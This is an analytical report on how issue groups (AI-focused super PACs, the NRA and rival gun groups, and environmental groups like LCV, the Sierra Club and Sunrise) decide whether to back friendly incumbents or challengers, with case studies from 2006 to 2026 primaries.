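Totals for the whole cycle depend on which groups a tracker includes. *The AI factions*, a Higher Ground Institute guide (Gage, 2026), put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) used White's figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) found that by late October the industry's side had spent $11 million on Democrats and $18.5 million on Republicans, who went on to have a bad year.

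Reports after the election gave Public First 10 winners among 17 congressional candidates and more than $63 million in spending. That sum is well above Gage's total for all the pro-safeguard super PACs, probably because it includes spending by the network's nonprofit. The drop from 10 wins in 11 primaries to 10 in 17 is what one would expect when a group moves into races whose results are in doubt. Gage's account of the November results lets us sort some of them:

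| Races | Network | Winners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primaries decided by early July | Leading the Future | 25 of 26 |
| Primaries decided by early July | Public First | 10 of 11 |
| Competitive general elections | Leading the Future | 0 of 3 |
| General election, Democrats named by Gage | Public First | 4 of 4 |
| General election, Republicans named by Gage | Public First | 1 of 5 |

Leading the Future's three losses included Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, on whom it spent $4.8 million, according to Stan. Flint, who counted as a success in July, was another of the losses in November. Gage says the network's wins came in safe seats, apart from Jared Moskowitz's in Florida, where he ran as a Democrat. If his race counts as competitive, the network won one of its four competitive races.

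Public First's results followed the national swing toward the Democrats almost exactly, which makes it hard to credit or blame its money. Gage gives the same warning about two groups that campaigned against the industry's allies, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. All 10 candidates they targeted in the general election lost, but most were Republicans. The swing can't easily explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democrat in California whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, though a single case can't show that the group's money caused it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers at least a major reason for their choice in the congressional races, but they think it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results, because more voters cited other issues.

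The two networks avoided most close races in November. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that a few days before the general election, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the primary money did go to races that were in doubt, largely because $21.3 million went to New York's 12th district.

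Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks had pulled back because the public had turned against AI. That may be true, but the experiments also suggest that persuasion hardly works in general elections, which is another good reason to spend in primaries. Neither reason explains the roughly $10 million that Leading the Future spent on the general election, which Stan says went mostly to safe seats. Ads there can't do much to change who wins, so they make more sense as part of an access strategy.

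### Does the threat of a primary change how incumbents behave?

Primary challenges to incumbents nearly always fail. Kamarck and Wallner (2018) report in *Anticipating Trouble*, a joint study by Brookings and the R Street Institute, that only 2.8% of the members of Congress who sought re-election since 1970 lost a primary. The rate for the House in 2026, from the figures given earlier, is 3.6%. These rates somewhat understate how many members primaries remove, because some who expect to lose retire instead.

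A failed challenge can still help a group if other members of Congress change their behavior to avoid being challenged themselves. Kamarck and Wallner interviewed members and concluded that this happens. Members said they cultivate advocacy groups, or at least try not to provoke them, and consider the groups' scorecards before controversial votes. One Republican said party leaders try to persuade groups not to score bills the leaders want to pass. The interviews were informal, and politicians may misjudge their own motives, but the members had little reason to exaggerate how much outside groups worry them.

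The study also compares senators' voting records before and after their primaries. Senator Mitch McConnell, who faced a primary in 2014, agreed with Rand Paul, his more conservative colleague from Kentucky, on 71% of contested votes in 2011–12, 85% in 2013–14 and 67% in the next two years. Orrin Hatch of Utah faced a primary in 2012, two years after a fellow Utah senator lost renomination. His rating from the Club for Growth, a group that favors low taxes and backs conservative challengers, rose from 53% in 2007 to 99% in 2011, then fell to 44% by 2014.

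These patterns fit the theory, but two senators are a very small sample. The Senate also votes on different things each year. Republicans took control in 2015 and McConnell became majority leader, which could have changed how often he and Paul agreed even if McConnell had never faced a primary. Robert Boatright, a leading scholar of primary challenges, wrote in *Getting Primaried* (2013) that researchers cannot conclusively measure whether incumbents change their behavior to ward off challengers. Kamarck and Wallner quote this and offer their interviews as a partial substitute. They also cite research by Shigeo Hirano and colleagues, who found little evidence that members with more extreme voting records did better in primaries. Members may therefore overestimate the danger, but a group can benefit from their fear as long as it lasts.

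The effect, if it is real, seems strongest on visible actions that take little effort, and seems to fade after the primary. After Bernie Sanders' strong run in the 2016 presidential primaries, 16 Democratic senators signed his Medicare for All bill, although nobody planned to act on it soon. For a single-issue group, this suggests that the threat of a primary can get votes and signatures from a reluctant member. The threat is much less promising as a way to turn that member into a champion, because a group can't easily score the sustained work that a champion does.

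### What a group can reasonably assume

The experiments and the bell curve together give rough ranges for three kinds of race. For a low-profile open seat, suppose the group reaches half of the voters and persuades 1.2% to 4.5% of them, the range from the primary experiments. For a saturated open race, where both sides advertise heavily and voters have heard the arguments many times, suppose it reaches everyone but persuades at most about 0.5%, as in general elections. That figure may be a little low, because voters can't choose by party label even in a famous primary. For a challenge to an incumbent, suppose the group does as well as in the low-profile race but the incumbent starts 20 to 30 points ahead.

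| Race | Voters who switch | Rise in the favorite's chance of winning | Rise needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-profile open seat, about even | 0.6% to 2.3% | 5 to 17 points | 8 points |
| Saturated open seat, about even | 0 to 0.5% | 0 to 4 points | 8 points |
| Challenge to an incumbent | 0.6% to 2.3% | Less than 1 to 4 points | 16 points |

The last column uses the same invented values as before. It is higher for the challenge because the incumbent will probably still be in office afterward. These ranges leave out the early help that can make an unknown candidate viable. That help could be worth much more than any late advertising, but nobody has measured it well. The ranges also leave out opponents' reactions, which may include running their own ads.

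On these assumptions, a group can justify choosing between two friendly candidates solely by its effect on the result only in the low-profile race, and only if its campaign works fairly well. In a saturated race or against a friendly incumbent, the group must either see a much larger difference between the candidates or expect its stand to influence politicians elsewhere.

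## Why do gun-rights groups usually back the friendly incumbent?

Incumbents rarely lose primaries, so a group that opposes a friendly one is unlikely to change who holds the seat. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest US gun-rights group, has a written rule that leads it to back friendly incumbents for a different reason. Its leaders think politicians will take risks for the group only if they trust it to stand by them.

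### How the NRA grades and endorses candidates

The NRA's PAC, the Political Victory Fund (NRA-PVF), grades candidates for federal and state office and endorses some of them. A guide to the grades from NRA-PVF (2015) defines them roughly like this:

| Grade | Who gets it |
| --- | --- |
| A+ | A legislator with an excellent voting record who has also worked hard to promote gun rights |
| A | A solidly pro-gun candidate, usually with a record on key votes |
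| AQ | A candidate with no voting record who gave pro-gun answers to the NRA's questionnaire |
| B | A generally pro-gun candidate who may have opposed some pro-gun reform or supported some restriction |
| C | A candidate with a mixed record |
| D | A candidate who usually supports gun control |
| F | A consistent opponent, or a leader of gun-control efforts |
| ? | A candidate who refused to answer the questionnaire |

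The NRA gives an A+ to legislators who champion gun rights and an A to those who reliably vote for them. A newcomer can get at most an AQ, however strong their promises, because newcomers are graded only on a questionnaire.

*NRA-PVF Endorsement Policy* (2010), published by the NRA's lobbying arm, the Institute for Legislative Action (NRA-ILA), commits the group to an "incumbent-friendly" policy of supporting pro-gun incumbents who seek re-election. NRA-ILA's *The How & Why Behind NRA-PVF's Endorsement Policies* (2010) says this applies even against pro-gun challengers, because a voting record is better evidence than a statement. A challenger who wins anyway gets the same preference at the next election.

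Neither text sets a minimum grade. An incumbent must have voted with the NRA on key issues, and the NRA decides which votes are key. It usually announces its endorsements close to the election, partly because there are still votes to grade. Legislators therefore can't get the endorsement early and then vote as they like.

For candidates without a record, the staff read their questionnaires and campaign literature, interview them and consult local members. They also consider whether the candidate can win, and they may endorse nobody.

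The NRA's endorsements show how it chooses among several friendly candidates. Florida Politics reported its picks for Florida's August 2024 state legislative primaries. The NRA endorsed four Republican House incumbents, all with A grades, two of whom had AQ challengers. It also endorsed two Republicans who weren't incumbents, each running against a rival who had not returned its questionnaire. It endorsed nobody in 15 other Republican primaries.

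When no incumbent is running, the NRA sometimes chooses between friendly candidates, and it tends to prefer the one with experience in office. In Alabama's 2026 Senate runoff it endorsed Barry Moore, a sitting member of the House, over Jared Hudson, a former Navy SEAL who runs a firearms training center and had an AQ rating, which the NRA gives to pro-gun candidates without a voting record. *Why Did NRA Political Victory Fund Endorses Alabama Incumbent?* (2026), from the gun-rights news site Bearing Arms, defends the choice as sticking with the incumbent, although neither man held the Senate seat. The article also says that Hudson might well be the more pro-gun of the two and that there would be some awkwardness if he won.

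### Why a group would bind itself this way

Chris Cox, then the NRA's chief lobbyist, and his staff had to persuade legislators to cast votes that could hurt them with voters at home. In their 2010 policy, they warned that the NRA "would lose all credibility" by abandoning friends who had stood by it. The warning makes sense as part of a repeated game, in which the same players meet many times and can respond to each other's past actions.

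Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a hard vote does a legislator 6 units of political harm, and that the group's help in the next primary, which goes only to those who cast the vote, does 10 units of good. A legislator who is sure of the help will vote yes. But if the group switches to any challenger who promises more, and such a challenger turns up half the time, the help is worth only 5 units on average, and the legislator should avoid the vote. Voting yes makes sense only if the legislator is at least 60% sure that the group will keep its word.

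If only one election mattered, a gun-rights group would have no reason to keep its rule of backing friendly incumbents. The incumbent can't take back a vote already cast, so the group would do best to back whichever candidate will be better from now on. But other legislators see whom the group backs. Suppose the challenger is worth 3 more to the group than the incumbent, and switching makes each of 200 other friendly legislators 2 percentage points less likely to cast the next hard vote, worth 1 each. The group then loses 4 to gain 3. With only 50 friendly legislators watching, it loses 1 to gain 3 and should switch. A large, established group therefore has much more reason to follow the rule than a new group with few allies in office.

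The rule works only if the group also withdraws its help from legislators who vote against its position. If they got the 10 regardless, they would only lose 6 by casting a hard vote. The NRA has been quick to impose this penalty. NRA-ILA's *NRA Downgrades Sen. Tester's Rating to a D* (2018) announced a lower grade for Jon Tester, a Montana Democrat, after he voted against confirming Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court.

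The case of Brian Mast also gives some support to the NRA's distrust of promises. Mast, a Florida Republican, won a House seat in 2016 with an AQ grade and $30,000 in NRA campaign support. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, he proposed banning AR-15 rifles, and the NRA cut his grade to F, according to The Trace (2018), a news site that covers guns.

A published rule probably also makes it easier for the NRA to make peace with a challenger it opposed, because the challenger can see that the group would have opposed any challenger. In the 2012 race for Kentucky's open 4th district seat, the NRA backed Alecia Webb-Edgington, a state lawmaker, while the smaller National Association for Gun Rights backed Thomas Massie, according to Louisville Public Media's *Gun Rights Groups Make Conflicting Endorsements In Fourth District Primary* (2012). Massie won, and the NRA later gave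 him an A.

### What the rule costs

The NRA's endorsement rule protects an incumbent who only votes for gun rights as much as one who also writes the bills. The NRA reserves its A+ for legislators who do more than vote, but an incumbent doesn't need an A+ to be endorsed. The Trace found that about 93% of Republican candidates in 2018 had an A− or better, so the grades barely distinguish one Republican from another.

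The rule also makes it harder for better allies to get into office. A challenger who would champion gun rights has to beat an incumbent who advertises the NRA's endorsement, and may not run again after losing once. The group could easily spend decades with a reliable vote in a seat that might have produced a leader. Meisels found that issue PACs in general also fund newcomers who campaign on their issue, but a strict incumbent rule limits that to seats without a friendly incumbent.

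Voters and politicians learn little from a predictable endorsement. In 2010 the NRA endorsed 97% of Republican House incumbents, according to Truthout's *The Myth of NRA Dominance Part II*, and from 2004 to 2010 it endorsed 106 House candidates who had no opponent. Incumbents who can take the endorsement for granted have little reason to do extra work to earn it.

### Harry Reid and the problem of deciding who is a friend

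In 2010 Harry Reid of Nevada, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, faced the Republican Sharron Angle. This was a general election, but it tested the rule of backing friendly incumbents because Reid had a strong claim to be one. *NRA refuses to endorse Reid or Angle in U.S. Senate race*, in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, describes his record on guns. The NRA credited him with an important part in passing a 2005 law that shields gun makers from lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. He voted to repeal Washington, DC's gun ban and to allow guns in national parks, and he obtained federal money for a $61 million shooting range near Las Vegas. At the range's dedication Wayne LaPierre, who ran the NRA, called him "a true champion of the Second Amendment."

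Cox also had a reason to care about Reid's position as Democratic leader. If Reid lost, the next leader might be Dick Durbin or Charles Schumer, who were both less friendly to the NRA.

Many NRA members were furious at the idea of endorsing Reid. The NRA set up a phone message with an option to press one for calls about him. Gun Owners of America, a smaller and stricter group, gave Reid an F and endorsed Angle. Gun Digest's *Gun Owners Nationwide Must Rally To Defeat Harry Reid* shows that the group had been warning its supporters that the NRA might endorse Reid.

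In August the NRA announced that it would endorse neither candidate. Cox restated the NRA's preference for incumbents who had voted with it on key issues, but said Reid had lost the endorsement because of his votes to confirm Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan to the Supreme Court (NRA-PVF, *Chris W. Cox On The 2010 Nevada U.S. Senate Race*, 2010). Reid's campaign pointed out that the NRA had still given him $4,950, and he won in November.

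Neutrality was a moderate penalty, since Reid lost the endorsement but the NRA didn't help his opponent. Danny Gonzales, a Nevada political scientist, thought this was probably wise because Reid might remain majority leader. But the decision made the promise less reliable for other Democrats, because the NRA had counted a vote on a judge as a vote on guns, and a majority leader could hardly vote against his own president's nominee. A writer on the gun-control side argued at HuffPost that the NRA would always want more, however much a politician gave it. Although this was an opponent's view, a Democrat considering a hard vote for the NRA could reasonably have shared that worry.

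The NRA's neutrality didn't satisfy its critics on the other side either. Larry Pratt of Gun Owners of America said in The American Spectator's *Harry Reid and the NRA* that the damage was done even without a formal endorsement.

### What stricter rivals change

Gun Owners of America and the National Association for Gun Rights compete with the NRA for members and donors. They have less to lose by offending incumbents, so they can campaign against those the NRA protects. The NRA can then keep its promises to moderate allies while the stricter groups give those allies a reason to worry about a primary, which would be hard for one group to do alone. Nobody has to plan this, and the record looks more like rivalry than teamwork.

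Reid's case suggests that the rivalry also makes it hard for the NRA to reward a useful ally with an imperfect record on gun rights, because a competitor is ready to tell the NRA's members about it.

The same competition set Massie against the NRA in 2017. The NRA supported the Fix NICS Act, which gave states incentives to send more records to the federal background check system. House leaders attached it to a bill allowing people with concealed-carry permits to carry guns across state lines. Massie, who led the House Second Amendment Caucus, wanted only the carry bill and was one of 14 Republicans who voted against the package, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Richard Hudson (2017). NRA-ILA (2017) had publicly accused him of spreading misinformation. Gun Owners of America took his side, as it recounts in *2A Caucus Vs NRA*. RedState's *NRA Fires Back at Misleading Claims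 About the "Fix NICS" Bill* (2017) quotes an NRA spokesman dismissing an unnamed gun group as "nothing more than a fundraising entity."

In 2018 the NRA cut Massie's grade from A to B, apparently because of this dispute. Under the NRA's rule, a legislator can lose protection by taking a harder line on gun rights than the NRA does, as well as by being more moderate.

### Thomas Massie's primary in 2026

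President Trump wanted Massie out of Congress and chose Ed Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL, to run against him. Both candidates said they supported gun rights, so gun groups had a choice between an incumbent who had long championed their cause and a challenger who would probably vote their way most of the time.

The NRA endorsed neither Massie nor Gallrein and still rated Massie a B, according to Bearing Arms' *Gun Owners Could Play Key Role in KY-4 Outcome* (2026). The National Association for Gun Rights criticized Gallrein for refusing to fill out its survey and for saying the state should enforce existing gun laws. In *KY*, an email sent on primary day, Gun Owners of America called Massie an "A+ rated CHAMPION" and asked members to vote, phone their friends and forward the message.

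Giffords' *The Gun Lobby's Influence Over GOP Nominating Contests Has Collapsed* (2026) tallies gun groups' support for Massie. Giffords, a gun-control group cofounded by former Representative Gabby Giffords, found some texts and emails, one $2,000 PAC donation, and no ads. The searches of federal filings it cites for this race look for committees with "gun rights" in their names, so they wouldn't show money from the NRA or Gun Owners of America. But no gun group has pointed to a serious ad campaign for Massie that Giffords missed.

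Most of the $37 million spent on the Massie-Gallrein race came from PACs funded by pro-Trump billionaires, pro-Israel groups and donors who remain secret (Sonka, *A record-shattering $37M was spent on Kentucky's Massie-Gallrein race*, 2026). Massie lost 55% to 45% (Bloomberg Government, *Massie's Kentucky Loss Extends Trump Purge of Republican Critics*, 2026). He had averaged 77.4% in the three primaries he faced after first winning the seat, by Ellis's calculation (*KY-4*, 2026).

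### Have gun groups lost their power in Republican primaries?

Giffords told Republican members of Congress that the result showed they no longer had anything to fear or gain from gun groups. It cited Massie's case alongside that of Senator John Cornyn of Texas, who had helped write a bipartisan gun law in 2022. Gun groups called Cornyn a traitor, and Gun Owners of America endorsed his challenger, Ken Paxton. But Giffords found only a couple of quiet endorsements, one donation and no ads against Cornyn. In its poll of Texas Republican primary voters, gun rights came tenth out of 11 priorities, and only 5% remembered hearing about the 2022 law during the campaign. Attacks on Cornyn over guns worked less well than attacks over immigration or his loyalty to Trump.

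Paxton beat Cornyn in the runoff. Knighton (2026), a gun-rights writer, replies in *Giffords Takes Wrong Lesson from Massie, Cornyn Defeats* that the two races can't show that gun-rights groups lack influence, because the groups sat them out. He says many gun-rights advocates stepped aside because Massie's criticism of Israel had made him toxic, and that Giffords would have a case if they had backed Massie and lost, or opposed Cornyn and he had won.

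Knighton is right about influence on results. The 5% figure also fits his explanation, since voters don't remember an attack that nobody advertised. Giffords answers that Paxton's campaign would have run ads about guns if its own research had shown they worked, which is plausible but only indirect evidence. Even a large effort by gun groups probably wouldn't have saved Massie. He lost by 10 points, so about 5% of voters would have had to switch, far more than outside groups can usually persuade in a race full of ads. Trump's chosen candidates were also hard to beat. 50+1's *We tracked every candidate in the 2026 primaries* (2026) found that the non-incumbents he endorsed won 41 of 45 contested primaries through June.

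Giffords has a better case on whether the groups keep their promises. Other legislators can also learn from a lost race whether a group stands by its friends. Massie had written the bills that gun groups wanted, and the groups that praised him most gave him very little when he needed help. Knighton's explanation makes this worse, because it means an unrelated issue can cancel a group's protection. The NRA's 2010 policy justifies ignoring other issues on the grounds that they would divide gun owners. In Kentucky, though, backing Massie would also have divided gun owners, many of whom supported Trump. The NRA had at least warned Massie by giving him a B, but Gun Owners of America had no such excuse.

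### Four decisive wins out of 1,038

The value of the promise also depends on how much the endorsement helps. The Truthout article, which argues that the NRA's power is largely a myth, compared House candidates with and without the NRA's endorsement in general elections from 2004 to 2010. Its regressions covered races decided by 20 points or less and controlled for each side's spending and the district's partisan lean. Incumbents of both parties and Republicans in open seats got no statistically significant benefit. Republicans challenging Democratic incumbents did about 2 points better with the endorsement, which matches an earlier study of the 1994 and 1996 elections.

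The NRA made 1,038 endorsements in the four elections. Of these, 56 went to such challengers, and 19 of those challengers won. Four of the 19 won by 4 points or less, which is how far the margin moves if 2% of voters switch sides.

The count is weak evidence about primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels and an endorsement could matter more. Even in general elections, a modest benefit could easily go undetected, because at least 90% of Republican incumbents had the endorsement in each of these years, which left few without it for comparison. If the endorsement helps candidates raise money, controlling for spending hides that benefit. The regressions also can't measure how many legislators voted with the NRA to avoid losing its support, or how many challengers never ran.

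Most of the 1,038 endorsements couldn't have decided the race, because 62% of the endorsed candidates won by at least 20 points. A group that backs friendly incumbents as a rule will always make many such endorsements, since it is mostly rewarding past votes.

The limited evidence from primaries is also unflattering to the NRA. The Trace reported that in 2018 the news site FiveThirtyEight counted 14 primary candidates with the NRA's endorsement. Eight of them won, a lower rate than for most other right-wing endorsers the site examined. Fourteen races are too few to measure an effect. But if legislators come to believe that the NRA's help in a primary wouldn't make up for the political damage from a hard vote, the promise of that help gives them no reason to cast the vote, even if the NRA always keeps its word.

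## How have environmental groups chosen between two allies?

Two of the main environmental groups in American elections, the League of Conservation Voters (LCV) and the Sierra Club, favor friendly incumbents as the NRA does, but they have made exceptions. In Maryland in 2008, both helped defeat a Democratic congressman who had a 92% score from LCV.

### What a scorecard leaves out

The League of Conservation Voters (LCV) publishes an annual scorecard of members of Congress with help from other groups. The advisory committee listed in its *National Environmental Scorecard* (2008) included people from the Sierra Club, Earthjustice and the National Audubon Society. The 2025 edition covers votes on democracy as well as climate and public lands, according to LCV's *Top 5 Stories* (2026), so a high score no longer reflects only environmental votes.

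The scores barely distinguish two reliable allies, because a vote counts the same whether the legislator wrote the bill or only voted for it. When Representative Joe Kennedy challenged Senator Ed Markey in the 2020 Democratic primary in Massachusetts, Kennedy had a lifetime score of 95% and Markey had 94%, as The Hill's *Green groups line up behind Markey ahead of looming Kennedy fight* reported. The one-point gap means little, because Markey's average covered four decades of votes and Kennedy's covered less than one. Markey had also introduced the Green New Deal, a resolution calling for rapid decarbonization and guarantees of jobs and housing, which Kennedy had cosponsored.

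Groups also have to compare a score with what the district would accept. The Sierra Club's (2021) endorsement guidelines for volunteers give the example of an incumbent who votes for the environment 60% of the time. They describe that record as "not very good" in a region with strong environmental support but potentially relatively strong elsewhere. Johnson (2012) wrote that the club's Maryland chapter also considered leadership when judging incumbents and might set a higher standard in a liberal district.

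### Who decides, and what they do about incumbents

In 2007, the League of Conservation Voters (LCV) had a committee of eight of its 25 board members make endorsement decisions, according to Roll Call's *Wynn Claims LCV Conflict of Interest* (2007). Its PAC, the LCV Action Fund, looks for candidates "who can win" and lists 163 endorsements in LCV's *2025-2026 Endorsements*.

The Sierra Club gives local volunteers more say. For a seat in Congress, the local chapter's executive committee and the national political team must each approve an endorsement, ordinarily by two-thirds. If they disagree, either can take the matter to the board of directors. The two-thirds threshold matters most when both candidates are allies, because the volunteers are then likely to split, and a 15-member committee that votes 9 to 6 can't endorse either candidate.

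The Sierra Club has a faster endorsement process for good incumbents. Its national team approves a list of them in advance, and chapters then skip the questionnaires and interviews, partly because a proven friend might find them insulting. The Sierra Club hopes that endorsing early will discourage primary challengers, but it gives up the leverage that the NRA keeps by endorsing late.

The guidelines suggest what to do in common situations, including these:

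| Situation | Suggested outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Good incumbent against an equally good or better challenger | Endorse the incumbent |
| Incumbent with generally good votes but a weak record on key issues, against a much better challenger with a credible campaign | No endorsement, or in rare cases the challenger |
| Average incumbent against a strong environmental challenger in a close race | Endorse the challenger |
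| Open seat, two equally good and equally viable candidates | No endorsement, or lesser help for both |
| Open seat, two or more strong friends and a strong candidate who is much less friendly | Usually endorse one of the friends |

A chapter that stays neutral in a primary between two allies can vote in advance to endorse whichever wins, and start campaigning as soon as the primary ends.

The Sierra Club prefers incumbents for the same reason the NRA does. Its *Endorsement FAQs* warns that the club will back a good incumbent over a stronger challenger, even if the challenger is a club volunteer or former employee. Chapters can't easily ignore this preference, because the club's *Guide to the Endorsement Form* (2024) lists giving too little weight to incumbency among the errors that can cause a proposed endorsement to fail.

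A chapter may still recommend a challenger in exceptional cases, if the challenger is already an environmental leader and can win. The guidelines treat such an endorsement as a statement that the incumbent deserves to lose. They also forbid volunteers to give candidates the detailed criteria, so although incumbents can easily learn that the club favors them, they have no official way to learn what would make them lose its support.

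### Donna Edwards and Al Wynn

Wynn represented Maryland's 4th district, a heavily Democratic seat outside Washington. Edwards, a lawyer and activist who ran a charitable foundation, challenged him in the 2006 primary with LCV's endorsement and lost by fewer than 3,000 votes. She ran again in 2008.

Between his two primaries against Edwards, Wynn held town hall meetings on global warming and campaigned heavily on the environment. He became chair of a House subcommittee on hazardous materials, and his League of Conservation Voters (LCV) score rose from 92% to 100%, according to Capital News Service (2008). He asked LCV to stay out of the race, but it endorsed Edwards. Its political director, Tony Massaro, told Roll Call that Wynn had "no record of being a champion of environmental issues," while Edwards had a 20-year record as one. Another LCV official criticized Wynn's vote for the 2005 energy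 bill and said he had made weak use of the subcommittee. "Frankly, in that district, we feel like we deserve better," he told Capital News Service. Wynn's campaign manager replied that Wynn had just gotten a $10 billion program into an energy bill and that LCV itself had praised it.

LCV's argument makes sense in a safe seat. Almost any Democrat who won there would vote its way most of the time, so the group gained little by keeping a member who did no more than that. But Wynn had improved after nearly losing his seat, and LCV still opposed him. That gives other incumbents less reason to improve when a group threatens them.

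Backing Edwards was also a poor way to show other legislators that LCV expected more than votes. She had sat on LCV's board since 2005, though she was on leave from it. Several board members and three employees had given money to her campaigns, and her foundation had made grants to LCV's sister charity. LCV said that everyone involved had disclosed these ties. The Federal Election Commission later considered a complaint about them, and its *Factual and Legal Analysis* found no reason to believe that LCV had made excessive contributions. Even so, an incumbent could easily conclude that LCV chose Edwards over Wynn because of her ties to the board.

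The League of Conservation Voters (LCV) spent $214,000 to promote Edwards in the House primary against Wynn. That was about 9% of the $2.38 million in ProPublica's *League of Conservation Voters Inc Independent Expenditures* tally for the 2008 cycle, a large share for one House primary. LCV and the Sierra Club together spent about $250,000. The service employees' union (SEIU) spent $1.1 million, and eight groups spent more than $1.7 million in all. The Realtors' association spent $309,000 for Wynn.

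Edwards won 58.9% to 36.9%, according to the Maryland State Board of Elections' *Official 2008 Presidential Primary Election results for Representative in Congress*. The environmental groups paid for about 15% of her outside help, so their money almost certainly didn't decide a race she won by 22 points. Wynn's other votes also hurt him with Democrats, and The Nation's *Progressive Upsets Compromising Congressman* puts his vote to authorize the Iraq war first among them. LCV's early support may have mattered more, because it helped make Edwards a serious candidate in 2006.

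Wynn had little opportunity to retaliate because the state had scheduled a special election for June to fill his seat. There is no evidence that he treated the groups differently in his last months in office. Edwards told Capital News Service that she relied on the expertise of many of the organizations that had supported her and would continue to do so in Congress.

### Ed Markey and Joe Kennedy

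The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), the Sierra Club, Environment America and the Sunrise Movement, a youth-led climate group, endorsed Markey before Kennedy entered the race in September 2019, so they were not yet choosing between the two. LCV endorsed him on August 20. *LCV Action Fund Endorses Senator Markey for Re-Election* (2019) called him a leader "who knows how to craft strong environmental policy." The NRDC Action Fund, the political arm of the Natural Resources Defense Council, endorsed him in January.

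Most of the groups spoke carefully about Kennedy. Deb Pasternak, who directed the Sierra Club in Massachusetts, called him "a climate fighter" whom the club had endorsed in the past, and said it preferred Markey for his leadership. Evan Weber, Sunrise's political director, was harsher. He credited Markey with persuading two more senators to sign the Green New Deal that month, and wondered whether Kennedy was putting his career ahead of the planet.

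The groups kept their promise when doing so looked risky. *Green groups lining up behind Markey in primary challenge* (Cama, 2025) reports a poll from a year before the primary that had Markey 14 points behind. If he had lost, the groups would have had to work with a senator they had opposed. But we can't tell from this race how much weight the older groups gave to Markey's role as a champion, because he was also the incumbent, and the Sierra Club's ordinary rule would have led it to the same choice.

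Markey won by 11 points. Sunrise's chapters had made hundreds of thousands of calls for him, held events and promoted him heavily online, and its director credited the group with helping him win the youth vote. Cama also considers young climate activists key to the victory. Nobody can separate the activists' effect from that of Markey's own campaign. A 25-point turnaround would have required about one voter in eight to switch sides, far more than outside groups usually persuade. The Hill reported that the groups planned to donate to Markey and canvass for him, but the report gave no amounts.

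Kennedy had given up his House seat to run, so after losing he could no longer deny the groups access in Congress. There is no evidence that he held the endorsements against them. LCV again endorsed Markey weeks before Representative Seth Moulton, another Green New Deal supporter, announced his 2026 primary challenge. PBS's *Massachusetts Sen. Markey wins primary over opponent who called for generational change* (2026) reported that Markey won that primary too.

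### Lincoln Chafee and the other party

Chafee was a Republican senator from Rhode Island, one of the most Democratic states. When he ran for re-election in 2006, the Sierra Club and LCV supported him, first against a more conservative Republican and then against the Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse, who also had a strong environmental platform. They did so partly because of their rules. The Sierra Club told members who complained that it generally endorsed incumbents with solid records, and that its Rhode Island committees and its national committee had all voted unanimously for Chafee.

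Grist, an environmental news site, reported that Senator Lincoln Chafee had scored 90% the year before, with a lifetime average of 78%. He was the only Republican on the Senate's environment committee to oppose President Bush's Clear Skies bill, and his vote kept it from reaching the floor. As a subcommittee chair, he also refused to take up a House bill that would have weakened the Endangered Species Act. A Democrat in the minority could have voted against both bills, but could not have blocked the House bill by refusing to take it up. Carl Pope, who ran the Sierra Club, said, "We are not going to dump our heroes overboard."

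Many Sierra Club members were furious. Their best argument was that every Republican who won helped the party's leaders control which bills the Senate voted on. Pope answered that environmentalism had to stay nonpartisan to make lasting progress. Susan Gobreski of LCV added that if groups supported parties instead of people, politicians would have no incentive to break with their own side.

Chafee won his primary but lost to Whitehouse by seven points. Democrats needed six more seats for a majority and gained six, including Chafee's. If he had won, the Senate would have been tied, Vice President Cheney would have broken ties, and Republicans would have kept the environment committee. The groups came close to helping their opponents stay in charge. They couldn't have known that in the spring, when Grist described a Democratic takeover of Congress as a very long shot, but a group that backs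 an ally in the other party has to consider the chance that the seat will decide control.

Whitehouse became one of the Senate's most persistent voices on climate change, so the groups' choice didn't hurt their cause. There is no evidence that he gave them less access because of it. An ally who loses one office may also win another. Chafee left the Republican Party in 2007 and was elected governor as an independent in 2010, according to WordDisk's *2006 United States Senate election in Rhode Island*. GoLocalProv's *Clean Water Action Endorses Chafee, Local Candidates* reports that another environmental group supported him in that race, citing his long record.

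### Sunrise and the older groups in 2026

Sunrise supported Markey because he had championed its main proposal, which its members had helped his office write. Its 2026 program was much broader. *Sunrise eyes Dem incumbent knockouts in Michigan, Tennessee* (Bravender, 2026) reports that the group promised its "most ambitious primary program ever" and backed challengers to two sitting Democrats, Shri Thanedar of Michigan and Steve Cohen of Tennessee. Sunrise's director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, said in the group's *Sunrise announces primary election plans* that Democratic leaders had failed and it was "time to clear house." Salon (2025) reported that the group was also widening its mission from climate to fighting authoritarianism.

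In the primary for the open seat in Illinois' 9th district, Sunrise endorsed Kat Abughazaleh, while the political arms of two older groups, LCV and NRDC, endorsed Daniel Biss (Bravender (2026), in *Green groups split in closely watched Dem primary*). A split like this gives the movement an ally whichever of the two wins. But each candidate can advertise an environmental endorsement, so voters who care about the environment learn little from the endorsements.

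The sharpest contrast came in Denver, where Sunrise endorsed Melat Kiros, a 29-year-old lawyer, against Representative Diana DeGette. DeGette had a 97% lifetime score from LCV and was a lead sponsor of a bill to end fracking's exemption from the Safe Drinking Water Act, according to GiveGreen, an LCV donation site. LCV had endorsed her in 2022. Under the Sierra Club's guidelines, she would almost certainly have counted as a good incumbent, whom the club would back even against a better challenger. In *Sunrise Movement Pushes Anti-War Candidates, Endorsing Melat Kiros in Denver*, Shiney-Ajay said the climate movement couldn't win without first fixing a broken political system. Kiros won the primary on June 30 (Center for American Women and Politics, *Results from the June 30th Primary in Colorado*, 2026). There is no evidence yet of whether DeGette has treated Sunrise or the older groups differently.

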